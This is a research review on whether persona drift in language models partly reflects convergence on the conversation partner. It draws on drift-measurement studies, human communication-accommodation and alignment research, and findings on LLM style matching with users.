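# Convergence on the conversation partner as a confound in measured persona drift

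## What does persona drift mean, and how could the conversation partner cause it?

Persona drift is a measured change in a language model's persona, the character it presents, over the course of a conversation. A programming assistant that says it has no preferences may, hours into a session, name a favourite language and defend the choice. A model playing a distractible student may end the chat calm and well organised. Such changes matter to companies that deploy chatbots and to researchers who use models to simulate patients or pupils. A simulated pupil whose character changes halfway through a lesson, for example, is of little use to a trainee teacher.

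Persona drift is usually explained by something in the model itself, such as its opening instructions losing influence or habits from its training returning. But the model may also be picking up the style and opinions of its conversation partner, which may be a person, another model, or a model playing a user. This is called convergence, an adjustment that makes two speakers more alike, and people do it too. It is hard to tell from existing experiments how much of persona drift is convergence, because most of them record how far a model has moved but not in which direction.

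### Where a persona comes from

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers train a chat model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. Predicting what a character in a story will do next requires some grasp of that character's aims and habits, so the model learns to imitate many people, real and invented. During post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they prefer. On this account, post-training refines one of the characters the model can already imitate, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

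Post-training gives a chat model an assistant default, the helpful-assistant persona it shows when nobody has assigned it another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude from their experiments in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training ties models to this persona only loosely.

The easy way to give a model a different persona is to describe it in the system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation. Training a persona in takes more work. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, did this for eleven personas in three models. They first wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each persona; for the humorous persona, one statement is about not being afraid to tease gently. A teacher model then answered a set of prompts while playing the persona, a smaller model answered the same prompts as itself, and training pushed the smaller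 model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. The researchers then trained the smaller model on 10,000 texts it wrote reflecting on its own character and 2,000 conversations it had with itself. The trained personas stayed in role more reliably than prompted ones when sent messages designed to make a model break character.

Researchers use "drift" both for personas assigned to a model and for the personality its provider specified. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) study assigned personas, and define a persona as a set of characteristics, behaviour and goals that a model is instructed to embody. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) use "persona drift" for a gradual move away from the provider-specified personality. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most careful definition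 in *ContextEcho*, where drift is a change in the observable manner of a model's replies relative to a matched reference conversation. They do not assume that the model has a lasting underlying identity, and their definition does not specify what caused the change.

### How a drift test runs

A drift test measures the persona at the start, lets the model hold a long conversation, and measures again. In an early example, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to be joyful and the other to reply only in French. To test the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a fixed probe question, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and a short program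 estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, the tested copy gradually stopped following its instructions.

Newer models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The friend was another model, instructed to listen attentively. After every four turns, four judge models read the latest stretch of dialogue, without seeing the persona's instructions, and rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. When the researchers did nothing to prevent drift, the average score fell from a baseline of 27.5 after turn 4 to 7.6 by turn 28.

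The partner is usually a model for practical reasons. Leins and colleagues, for example, ran 1,200 conversations, which would be a lot to ask of human volunteers. Lu and colleagues had three different models play the users so that the quirks of any one model would matter less.

The method of probing and the choice of baseline both affect what a test can show. A probe question may itself disturb the conversation, so Ding and colleagues, who studied real coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps, copy the session at a chosen point, ask the probe in the copy, and then discard the copy. For the baseline, Leins and colleagues use the model's own early behaviour. They note that this measures stability and not faithfulness to the persona, since a model that played the student badly from the start would be compared with its own bad performance. Ding and colleagues instead compare each session with meaningless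 filler text of the same length and turn structure, so a difference between the two cannot come from length alone.

### What the tests measure

Some tests give the model a questionnaire. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the model fill in a clinical self-report form for adult ADHD, still in character, after turns 3, 6 and 9 of a nine-turn conversation. They gave the form in a side branch, so neither the questions nor the answers entered the main dialogue.

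Other tests examine what the model writes in the conversation, either with a judge model, as in Leins and colleagues' study, or by counting features of the text. Ding and colleagues count hedging phrases, expressive words, dashes and paragraph breaks, among other things. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, have a judge model decide whether each line agrees with the persona description and whether it contradicts any earlier line by the same speaker. For a third score, the judge compares two sets of answers to diagnostic questions, those inferred from the dialogue so far and those implied by the description.

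Self-report questionnaires and ratings of the text can disagree about how much a persona has drifted. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used both on the same conversations, each on a scale from 0 to 36. For the student persona with strong symptoms, the self-report changed by 0.1 points over an open conversation, while the judges' rating fell by 4.0. The model could still describe the character correctly when asked, but showed less of it unprompted. It is unclear whether this counts as losing the persona. The researchers suggest that the later conversation may have given the student fewer occasions to show symptoms.

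The remaining tests represent the persona as a position in space and drift as movement. The coordinates can be either an embedding or a set of activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Activations are numbers that the model computes inside its own network as it reads and writes. Lu and colleagues recorded a model's average activations while it behaved normally and while it played hundreds of other roles. The line between those two averages is their Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it measures how assistant-like the model is at any moment.

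### Distance without direction

The drift score of Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating dialogues between models, shows what most of these measures leave out. Before the conversation begins, a model with an assigned persona answers probe questions such as what motivates it at this stage of its life. During the conversation it answers them again, in a separate call that leaves the dialogue untouched. The score compares the embeddings of the two answers:

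$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

Here $A^{(0)}$ is the answer before the conversation, $A^{(t)}$ is the answer at turn $t$, $E$ turns an answer into its embedding, and the cosine is of the angle between the two embeddings. The score is 0 when the embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Luo and Laban show that the score equals half the squared distance between the embeddings when both are scaled to length one.

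So the score measures how far an answer is from the baseline, but not whether it moved toward the partner, because the formula doesn't include the partner's answers. Suppose two later answers each lie 60 degrees from the baseline, on opposite sides of it, and the partner's own answer to the same question coincides with one of them. The other is then 120 degrees from the partner's answer, yet both score 0.5. Luo and Laban test for mirroring of the partner separately, by having judges read the whole dialogue for signs that a speaker has slipped into the other's role.

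Abdulhai and colleagues' consistency scores have the same gap. They compare a speaker's lines with the persona description or with that speaker's earlier lines, but not with the partner's. A simulated patient with depression who turns cheerful gets a lower score whether the cheerfulness came from the counsellor or from the model's training. The Assistant Axis is more informative than a distance because it shows whether a model is moving towards the Assistant or away from it. But the axis runs between the Assistant and other roles, and the partner may be anywhere relative to it, so movement along the axis doesn't show whether the model is moving towards the partner.

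Detecting whether a model moves towards its partner requires a second reference point, based on the partner. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues also scored whether the tested copy had begun to follow its partner's system prompt. Ko and Geiping first let each model talk to a copy of itself and note where it ends up, then pair different models and check whether each one's endpoint has shifted towards the other's. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied voice conversations between people and a model. In one of its conditions, the conversation moved steadily away from its starting frame, while the model moved closer to the user in the later turns. A score based only on distance from the starting frame would not have shown that the model was moving towards the user. The analysis was exploratory and its estimates for the later turns are uncertain, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

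### The confound

A confound is a cause that could produce the result a study attributes to something else, and that the study hasn't separated out. If a model drifts because it converges on its conversation partner, changing the partner should change the direction of the drift, whereas a persona that decays by itself should drift in the same direction with any partner.

Suppose a model starts at 70 on a formality scale from 0 to 100, talks to a casual partner at 40, and ends at 60. It could have converged a third of the way toward its partner, or its formal persona could be wearing off. If the model started again at 70 with a partner at 100, convergence of the same strength would raise it to 80, while the persona wearing off would lower it to 60. A score that records only distance would show a drift of 10 points in every case. Even a signed score could not separate the two causes if the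 experimenter used only the casual partner. Both causes could also act together, in which case their effects would add up to 20 points with the casual partner and cancel out with the formal one, making the model appear stable.

Real studies can be interpreted in the same two ways. Leins and colleagues told the listening friend to be empathetic, to reply in one to three sentences, and to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework. Such a listener shows no inattention or impulsiveness. A student who becomes more like the listener will show fewer symptoms, and so will a student whose persona is fading. Since every conversation had the same partner with the same instructions, the falling score fits either explanation. A restless, distractible friend would have made it possible to distinguish the two explanations.

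Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation partner helps shape how a persona comes across. They also ran a version in which fixed questions replaced the partner model. The 4.0-point fall in the judges' ratings shrank to 0.1, as we would expect if the live partner had caused the drift. But the fixed questions also kept returning to classroom situations in which the symptoms show, and this alone could have kept the ratings up.

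A conversation partner can affect a model without the model converging on them. Convergence requires the model to end up closer to this particular partner than it would have been otherwise. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the Assistant Axis. This shows that the partner's words mattered, but not that the model converged on the partner. For example, a distressed user can move a model away from its usual manner without making it sound distressed.

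Several other causes could leave a similar trace:

- Instruction decay: the opening instruction may lose its hold as the conversation grows longer.
- Return to the assistant default: the model may slide back into the persona its training gave it.
- Role confusion: the labels in the transcript may mislead the model about which of the two speakers it is.
- Feedback: when both speakers are models, each may copy the other's small slips until the slips become the norm.
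- Topic: some subjects call for a different manner, whoever brings them up.

Some of these can even make the model more like its partner. If the partner is a chat model in its default assistant persona, a model that returns to its own default will come to resemble the partner without having adopted anything from it.

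## How and why do people converge on the people they talk to?

The idea that speakers converge on their partners comes from research on human conversation, in which people become more alike in speech rate, pauses, loudness, posture and much else. Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, list studies that found this in languages as different as Hungarian, Cantonese and Thai. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some think speakers converge to gain approval, others that hearing a word makes it easier to say, and others that partners settle on shared names for things. These explanations lead to different predictions about when people converge and whether the effect outlasts the conversation.

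### Managing social distance

In the 1970s, Howard Giles and other social psychologists began developing what is now called communication accommodation theory. According to this theory, people adjust their speech partly to show their attitude to their listener, which is why Giles and Ogay describe communication as a barometer of social distance. Speakers converge when they want approval or to belong, and diverge when they want to set themselves apart. They often do this without realising it.

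If so, people who need approval more should converge more. Michael Natale found in 1975 that speakers who scored high on a measure of this need moved further towards their partner's loudness and pause length. People also converge more on those with more power. In role-plays set in a bilingual workplace in Quebec, foremen switched to the language of managers more than to that of workers, and salespeople in Taiwan converged more on their customers than the customers did on them. A wish to be liked can't explain every case, though. Thais who work in tourism often learn the visitors' languages, and Giles and colleagues accept that people may do this for practical gain.

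Speakers also converge on how they expect a partner to sound, which may differ from how the partner actually sounds. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire studied pairs of speakers who differed in status but sounded alike at first. The lower-status speakers began to talk faster and in a more standard accent, as they expected a high-status person to do, while the higher-status speakers slowed down and used a less standard accent. Their measured speech moved apart because each was converging on a stereotype of the other.

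People may diverge from a conversation partner to assert an identity. Bourhis and Giles (1977) recorded Welsh people who valued their nationality and were taking Welsh lessons. A man with a very English accent asked them about language learning, and in one question he called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners answered that question in broader Welsh accents than they had used for a neutral one. Some added Welsh words, and one woman was silent for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

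In a similar experiment in Belgium, a French-speaking Belgian questioned Flemish students in English and disparaged the Flemish. About half the students switched to Flemish, but only if the experimenter had drawn attention to both sides' group membership and the students had known from the start that the speaker was hostile to Flemish aims. In a follow-up under those conditions, the speaker asked the hostile question in French instead of English, and nearly all the students switched.

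### Priming

In *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) explain convergence without appealing to a social motive. They call it alignment, meaning that two speakers come to share a mental representation of something, such as a word, a grammatical construction or the situation they are discussing. They attribute alignment to priming. Hearing a construction activates the listener's representation of it, and because people use the same representations to understand and to speak, the listener becomes more likely to use that construction next. Pickering and Garrod hold that this happens automatically, with almost no mental effort and without the listener deciding to respond in kind.

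Some of Pickering and Garrod's best evidence comes from experiments by Branigan and colleagues (2000), in which a participant and a confederate of the experimenter took turns describing pictures. The confederate followed a script, and might describe a cowboy as "offering the banana to the robber" or as "offering the robber the banana". Participants tended to use the same construction for their next picture, even when it needed a different verb. The effect was considerably larger when the verb was the same, which Pickering and Garrod take as a sign that alignment at one level strengthens alignment at others. In another experiment, two speakers described pictures to a third person rather than to each other. They still tended to reuse each other's constructions, but the effect was weaker.

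Speakers can also come to share a whole way of describing something. Garrod and Anderson (1987) had pairs of players in separate rooms describe their positions in a maze that both could see on a screen. Some pairs talked about shapes, such as an "upside down T shape", while others counted along paths from a corner. The two members of each pair came to use the same scheme, and they seldom discussed which one to use.

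If priming causes convergence, it should happen whether or not the speakers like each other, be strongest in the next reply, and fade as the conversation continues. Priming need not bring the speakers' opinions together. Pickering and Garrod give the example of two people arguing about whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain. The two people must mean the same parties by those names, but they can go on disagreeing about which is better.

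People can also resist priming with some effort. In another maze experiment, seven-year-olds tended to keep using their partner's way of describing the maze even when it wasn't working. Older children and adults were twice as likely to try a new description when they had failed to understand the last one.

Other psychologists challenged the account as soon as it appeared. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004) argued that even basic speech perception uses mental resources, so understanding a partner may need controlled processing. Brennan and Metzing (2004) objected that the account ignores evidence that speakers adapt flexibly to particular partners. Pickering and Garrod responded in *The interactive-alignment model*, where they explained further what they meant by "automatic" and defended the view that speakers rarely need to work out what is in their partner's mind.

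### Agreements between partners

In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, Brennan and Clark (1996) emphasize that speakers adapt to particular partners. When two people settle on a name for an object, they temporarily agree on how to think of it, which Brennan and Clark call a conceptual pact. For example, two people sorting photographs of shoes might start calling one "the loafer" and keep the name even when it is the only shoe left and "the shoe" would do. With a new partner, either of them might go back to "the shoe". Pickering and Garrod themselves cite experiments in which a pair's names for objects became shorter and more alike with use, and changed when one of the speakers was replaced.

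Habit could also explain why a pair keeps using a name. *When conceptual pacts are broken* describes an experiment that distinguishes habit from agreement. A listener first settled on names for objects with one speaker. Then either that speaker or a newcomer used a different name for one of the objects. Listeners took longer to find the object when the original speaker used the new name than when the newcomer did, as we would expect if they thought the original speaker had broken an agreement. If they had only formed a habit of linking the object to its old name, the delay should have been the same with either speaker.

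Pronunciation seems to depend less on who is listening. People shorten and slur a word when they repeat it, and Bard and colleagues (2000) found that they do so just as much after a new listener arrives. So whether convergence is tied to one partner probably depends on the feature, and agreed names for things seem more likely to be tied to a partner than vowel length is.

### Style matching, liking and power

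Much of the large-scale evidence comes from function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, which people use whatever the topic and rarely notice choosing. *Linguistic Style Matching in Social Interaction* (Niederhoffer and Pennebaker, 2002) compared speakers' use of these words in two experiments and in transcripts of Richard Nixon talking to his aides on the Watergate tapes. In the experiments, students chatted online in pairs, with 130 students in the first and 32 in the second. The speakers matched each other both over whole conversations and from one turn to the next. But matching was unrelated to how well the participants or outside judges thought the conversation went.

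Psychologists later found a link between similar word use and romance. They scored 40 four-minute speed dates by how closely the two people's rates of function words matched. Both people wanted to meet again in a third of the pairs above the median and in 9 per cent of the other pairs. They also scored ten days of instant messages within each of 86 dating couples. Three months later, 77 per cent of the couples above the median were still together, compared with 54 per cent of the rest.

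A similarity score of this kind can't show that two people converged, because they may have talked alike before they met. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises this possibility and notes that earlier research had assumed the similarity arose during the conversation. People can also match each other's language without liking each other. Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation* recounts that Pennebaker came to think matching reflects how much attention people give each other. Hostile conversations on the Watergate tapes showed about as much matching as friendly ones.

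*Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) used a measure that comes closer to measuring convergence. It calculated how much more often a speaker's replies to a partner contain, say, an article when the partner has just used one than they do overall. The study covered eight classes of function words in 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 exchanges in the US Supreme Court. Lawyers echoed the justices more than the justices echoed them. Lawyers also echoed justices who later voted against them more than those who voted for them, perhaps because they most needed to persuade the opposing justices.

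On Wikipedia, editors echoed administrators, who have special powers over pages and users, more than they echoed ordinary editors. But administrators also echoed other people more than ordinary editors did, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Because administrators are elected, the researchers could compare the same people before and after they gained power. Future administrators already echoed others more than most editors did, and they did so less once promoted. Candidates who lost echoed others more afterwards. So people seem to differ in how readily they converge, and their position seems to shift them above or below their own usual level.

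Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, reanalysed the same two collections and disputed the effect of power. Their first statistical model partly reproduced it. In the Supreme Court, for example, a function word in a justice's remark raised the chance of the same kind of word in the reply more than one in a lawyer's remark did. When they accounted for the length of the remarks, the effect vanished or reversed. Longer remarks tend to have less predictable grammar, and unpredictable constructions prime more strongly, so the effect of length could be mistaken for deference.

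Xu and colleagues argue that counting echoed function words mostly captures automatic priming, though they do not deny that people accommodate to the powerful. The comparison of administrators before and after promotion is harder to dismiss because it follows the same people, but Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues did not control for length there either.

### Saying is believing

People adjust what they say as well as how they say it, and this can change what they think. In *Saying Is Believing*, Higgins and Rholes (1978) had students read a description of a man whose behaviour was open to interpretation and could be seen as persistent or stubborn, for example. The students then described him in writing for someone who, they were told, either liked or disliked him. Those who were told the reader liked him wrote more favourably.

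Higgins and Rholes then asked the students to recall the original text. Those who had written a favourable message remembered the text as more favourable than it was, and those who had written an unfavourable one remembered it as less favourable. Their own opinions of the man shifted in the same direction, and the effect was still there about two weeks later. Students who knew the reader's attitude but wrote no message did not show the effect, so it depended on putting the reader's view into their own words.

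Later experiments reproduced the effect and found limits to it. In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) had German students write for either a German or a Turkish reader. The students tailored their messages to both, but their memories shifted only when the reader was German. In *How Communication Goals Determine When Audience Tuning Biases Memory*, Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues (2008) found no shift when people tailored the message for other reasons, such as earning money or amusing the reader. The researchers think people come to believe a tailored message when they trust the audience's view and want to share it.

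Priming would explain why a writer repeats the reader's words, but not why a German reader should affect the writer's memory more than a Turkish one. A wish to share the reader's view would explain that difference. However, the experiments only show that people can change their judgement of one ambiguous stranger about whom they had no settled opinion. We can't assume that a committed socialist would change as easily after writing to a conservative.

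### Divergence in everyday conversation

The strongest evidence against priming as a general explanation comes from ordinary talk. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, analysed two collections of conversations that people in Britain had recorded in their daily lives, one with 6,616 turns by 92 speakers and the other with 95,169 turns by 2,020 speakers. They compared the grammar of each turn with the grammar of the partner's previous five turns and scored the overlap from 0 to 1.

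Any two English sentences share some grammar, so the researchers estimated how much overlap to expect by chance. They kept each person's turns in order but replaced the partner's with turns drawn at random from the rest of the collection. They also allowed for shared words, because repeating a verb such as "give" tends to repeat the grammar that goes with it. After these corrections, people repeated their partner's grammar less than expected by chance. The overlap in the turn straight after the partner's was 0.024 below chance in the smaller collection and 0.011 below in the larger, and it rose to about chance over the next few turns. Priming would produce the opposite pattern, with repetition highest at first and then fading.

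The shortfall is small, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim, in an account of the theory in The Psychologist, that dialogue is extremely repetitive. Even for words, the overlap between turns in the larger collection was only 9 per cent, about 3 points above chance. Healey and colleagues think the shortfall arises because speakers have to move the conversation forward. People reuse a partner's words to question, correct or add to what the partner said, and that requires different grammar. For example, when one speaker in their data mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary, the other replies, "Oh bugger Eileen!", which repeats the name but not the sentence structure.

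These results are compatible with the picture-description experiments. Healey and colleagues looked at all constructions together, so priming may still affect some of them, and those used in the experiments are rare in everyday talk. The task also matters. In an earlier study, Reitter and colleagues found that people repeated each other's grammar more than chance when one described a route to the other, but less than chance in telephone conversations on set topics. So priming probably does happen, but other demands outweigh it in ordinary conversation.

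People can converge in one respect while diverging in another. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) reviews a study in which people solving a problem together became less alike in wording and grammar but more alike in the meanings they expressed. This may be because the partners took on different roles, as a storyteller and a listener do. A later version of the 2004 alignment account, *Mechanisms of alignment*, gives a larger role to social cognition and to people's awareness of their own thinking.

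### Has a person who converges changed?

Personality usually means tendencies that a person shows across many situations and over years. By that standard, someone who speaks faster with a fast-talking friend has probably not changed personality. All three explanations tie convergence to the current conversation or partner. Priming fades, a conceptual pact applies to one partner, and the wish for approval depends on who the partner is. Giles and colleagues also note that people's speech is fairly stable from one encounter to the next. The conclusion that personality doesn't change is still an inference, because none of these experiments measured personality before and after a conversation. A direct test would be to observe the same person with a different partner and see whether the change persists.

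A person's readiness to converge may be part of their personality. In Natale's study, people who sought approval converged more than others, and the future Wikipedia administrators echoed others more before they had any power. Someone who sounds different with every friend may therefore be acting in character.

Some changes do last. The students who described a stranger to suit their reader still remembered him differently two weeks later. Giles and colleagues suggest that everyday convergence can add up to lasting changes in how a person or group speaks, as when immigrants take on a local dialect, but they leave the question of how this happens to long-term studies. Even lasting changes may be in opinion or accent rather than character. For example, an emigrant can come home after twenty years with a new accent but be just as shy as before.

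## Do language models take on the style of their conversation partner?

Language models pick up some of their conversation partner's style, often more than a person would in the same position. They repeat the partner's nouns and, to a lesser extent, follow the partner's use of articles, pronouns and other function words. After post-training, though, they copy very little dialect or informal style. GPT-4o appears to converge mostly in its first reply, so a drift test that uses that reply as its baseline can miss the change.

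### Measuring convergence

Style matching compares how often two speakers use a class of words, such as articles. If one speaker uses the class at rate $a$ and the other at rate $b$, the score is

$$\text{style matching} = 1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

If articles make up 8 per cent of the partner's words and 6 per cent of the model's, the difference is 2 and the sum is 14, so the score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. The score is 1 if both speakers use a word class at the same rate and 0 if only one of them uses it. A high score doesn't prove convergence, since the model may use 6 per cent articles with everyone. A rising score doesn't show which speaker changed, because swapping the two rates gives the same result.

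Coordination treats the two speakers separately. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used it to study Wikipedia editors and Supreme Court lawyers, and it works for any feature that a message either has or lacks:

$$\text{coordination} = P(\text{reply has it} \mid \text{partner's message has it}) - P(\text{reply has it})$$

Suppose a model writes 100 replies, and 36 of them contain a negation such as "not". Of the 100 messages it replies to, 40 contain a negation, and so do 24 of the replies to those 40. The coordination score is 24/40 minus 36/100, or 0.24. A score of 0 would mean that the partner's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean divergence. Researchers measure how far the partner follows the model by doing the same calculation with the partner's replies.

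Coordination has weaknesses too. If 95 of the 100 replies contain an article anyway, the score for articles can't exceed 0.05, however closely the model follows its partner. Length can also inflate the score. Long messages are more likely to contain a negation, and if they draw long replies, those replies are more likely to contain one too. Xu and colleagues raised a similar objection to the findings about power in human conversation.

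Neither measure distinguishes convergence from the effects of a shared topic. Two people explaining how to bake bread will both write "flour" and "oven" and give instructions such as "Leave it for an hour", even if neither has seen what the other wrote. David Reitter and Johanna Moore dealt with this problem by comparing repetition within a conversation with repetition between conversations. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) later applied this method to models in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*. The researcher takes a grammatical construction from the second half of a conversation and checks whether it occurred in the first half of that conversation and in the first half of an unrelated one, which can't have influenced it.

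Suppose 50 of 100 constructions occur in the first half of the same conversation and 42 in the first half of the unrelated one. The 42 show how often constructions recur without contact between the speakers, and the additional 8 may be due to convergence. But a difference in topic could also account for those 8, so the conversations should all be on the same topic.

### Putting models into human conversations

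Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) compared models with people directly in *Do language models accommodate their users?* by having models take over one side of existing conversations. They used 707 everyday dialogues from material for learners of English, 1,000 film dialogues and 1,000 radio interviews. Each model received the first five turns and then wrote one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on, while the other speaker's lines stayed the same. Each of the model's lines therefore had a human counterpart written in reply to the same message. The researchers measured how closely the model's line, the human line and a line drawn at random from the same collection each followed that message.

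They tested sixteen models from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Eight were pretrained models, and the other eight were the instruction-tuned versions, which had also been through post-training.

The researchers used style matching to compare the length of the lines and their use of nine classes of function words. They also measured how many proper nouns a line shared with the partner's message, and its token novelty, which is the share of its words that did not appear in that message. Lower novelty means more convergence. (The formula printed in the paper gives the share that did appear.)

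Sixteen models and three collections give 48 combinations. The models followed the partner significantly more closely than the random lines did in 39 of these for length, 41 for token novelty and all 48 for proper nouns. They over-converged, meaning they followed the partner more closely than the human speakers did, in 30 combinations for length, 38 for token novelty and 17 for proper nouns.

The human speakers didn't always match their partners closely. In the film dialogues, their lines matched the partner's function words better than random lines did for only one of the nine classes, probably because screenwriters wrote both sides. The models' results also varied between collections. In the radio interviews, for example, the models often repeated fewer of the partner's words than the human speakers did, but matched the length of the partner's turns more closely.

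Pretrained models generally converged more than instruction-tuned ones. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same style, while instruction tuning encourages it to add something new. Proper nouns were the exception, since the instruction-tuned models repeated more of them than people did. Larger models converged slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not significant.

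Some of the apparent over-convergence came from the models' own habits. The largest pretrained Llama model used quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", less often than people did, and by a similar margin whether or not the partner had just used one. Quantifiers are fairly rare in these dialogues, so a reply without one usually matched the message before it. Such habits could also lower a model's score. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model matched its partners less well because it used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47 per cent of its turns.

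A model's style seems to depend on its own side of the conversation as well as its partner's. Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first line with the five turns before it. On most measures, the line was more similar to the turns of the speaker the model was replacing than to the partner's. The human speakers' lines showed the same pattern. In a persona test, the model's earlier turns are in its assigned character, so they may help maintain the persona while the partner's turns weaken it.

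### Reusing the partner's grammar

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, examined the grammar of the same sixteen models' replies in the everyday dialogues. A parser broke each message down into rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun". Eberstadt counted what share of the rules in the partner's last message recurred in the reply. The pretrained models reused 14 to 17 per cent of them and the instruction-tuned models 19 to 26 per cent. Every instruction-tuned model reused more than the human speakers did.

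The instruction-tuned models' replies used a wider range of rules, so they had more in common with any message, including unrelated ones. This is why the result seems to contradict the finding that instruction tuning reduces convergence. When Eberstadt adjusted for the number of rules in the reply, the result reversed, and the instruction-tuned models' odds of reusing one of the partner's rules were about 40 per cent lower than the pretrained models'. With the same adjustment, the pretrained models' odds were 2 to 2.5 times the human odds. Five of the instruction-tuned models were somewhat above the human level, and the other three did not differ detectably from it.

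The pretrained models over-converged on grammar, while the instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the chatbots people use, over-converged only slightly or not at all. All sixteen models shared more rules with the real message than with an unrelated one, but topic may still explain this, because the unrelated message was usually about something else. Topic is less of a problem for the comparison with people, who were replying to the same messages.

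### Conversations with ChatGPT

In these experiments the partner's lines were fixed in advance, so the partner couldn't react to what the model wrote. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now more than three years old. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and calculated how much each side coordinated with the other.

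| Coordination in English | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT following its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users following ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People giving technical support | 0.020 | 0.103 |

The score of 0.068 means that, on average, a reply was 6.8 percentage points more likely to contain a given class of function word when the user's message contained that class than it was overall. That is about twice the users' score. The users followed ChatGPT about as much as people follow each other, which suggests that the asymmetry comes from the model. The model also scored higher than the users in the other seven languages. Its average for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while the users' average ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian.

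The noun score is harder to interpret because a chatbot that answers a question about a story will probably have to mention the story. Blevins counted common nouns that have at least one synonym, so the model could have chosen a different word. Shared topic is unlikely to explain the whole score, because people giving technical support also have to stay on the questioner's topic, and they scored only 0.103. Length may matter more, since the ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as much text as the technical support ones, and a longer reply has more chances to repeat a noun.

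Length may also explain some of the differences between kinds of function word. The model's coordination was only 0.022 for prepositions, which nearly every long reply contains, but 0.213 for negations, which a reply can more easily omit.

Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, also found that models adapt to their users' style more than users adapt to theirs. They studied 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They tested whether one side's past style predicted the style of the other side's next message, and found that the users' style predicted the models' more often than the reverse.

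### When models converge

In the WildChat conversations, coordination did not consistently rise or fall over time. Blevins looked for a trend in 32 cases (two speakers, two kinds of word and eight languages) and found a significant trend in ten of them, some upward and some downward. In Russian, for example, both the model and its users followed each other's function words more as conversations went on, while in Portuguese both did so less.

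A steady coordination score means that the model responded to each new message about as strongly as to the one before, not that it converged at the beginning and then stopped. Blevins points out that two speakers who keep responding to each other this way could still grow more alike over a conversation.

In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong looked more closely at the beginning of conversations. They took 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and measured how often each message used ten kinds of function word. They compared each reply with the message it answered and with a message from another user chosen at random. The difference in similarity shows how much more closely the model matched its own user than the other one.

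This difference was 0.171 in the model's first reply, on a scale where two messages with the same mix of function words score 1. It averaged 0.068 over the next ten replies and showed no trend. (Blevins's 0.068 is a coordination score, so the match is a coincidence.) The users, by contrast, began closer to their baseline and slowly became more like the model, mainly in how often they wrote "I" and "you".

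Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o adapts strongly at first and then settles at a lower but stable level. This could be because the first reply is based on only one message, whereas later replies also build on the model's own earlier ones. Later user messages may also contain less style to match, since half of all user messages were no longer than about 18 words. Topic probably contributes to the gap too, because the random messages came from conversations on any topic, and the largest similarities were in articles and prepositions, which depend more on topic than pronouns do.

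Kandra and colleagues found more gradual change when they paired GPT-4o with itself. They gave seventeen agents the same instructions except for a description of how each should speak, and had every agent talk to every other about what makes a day a good day. They excluded 12 of the 136 conversations, which had got stuck in repetition. They then compared how often agents repeated constructions within and between conversations, counting only constructions that the partner had used in the first half. All the conversations had the same topic, so topic could not explain a difference.

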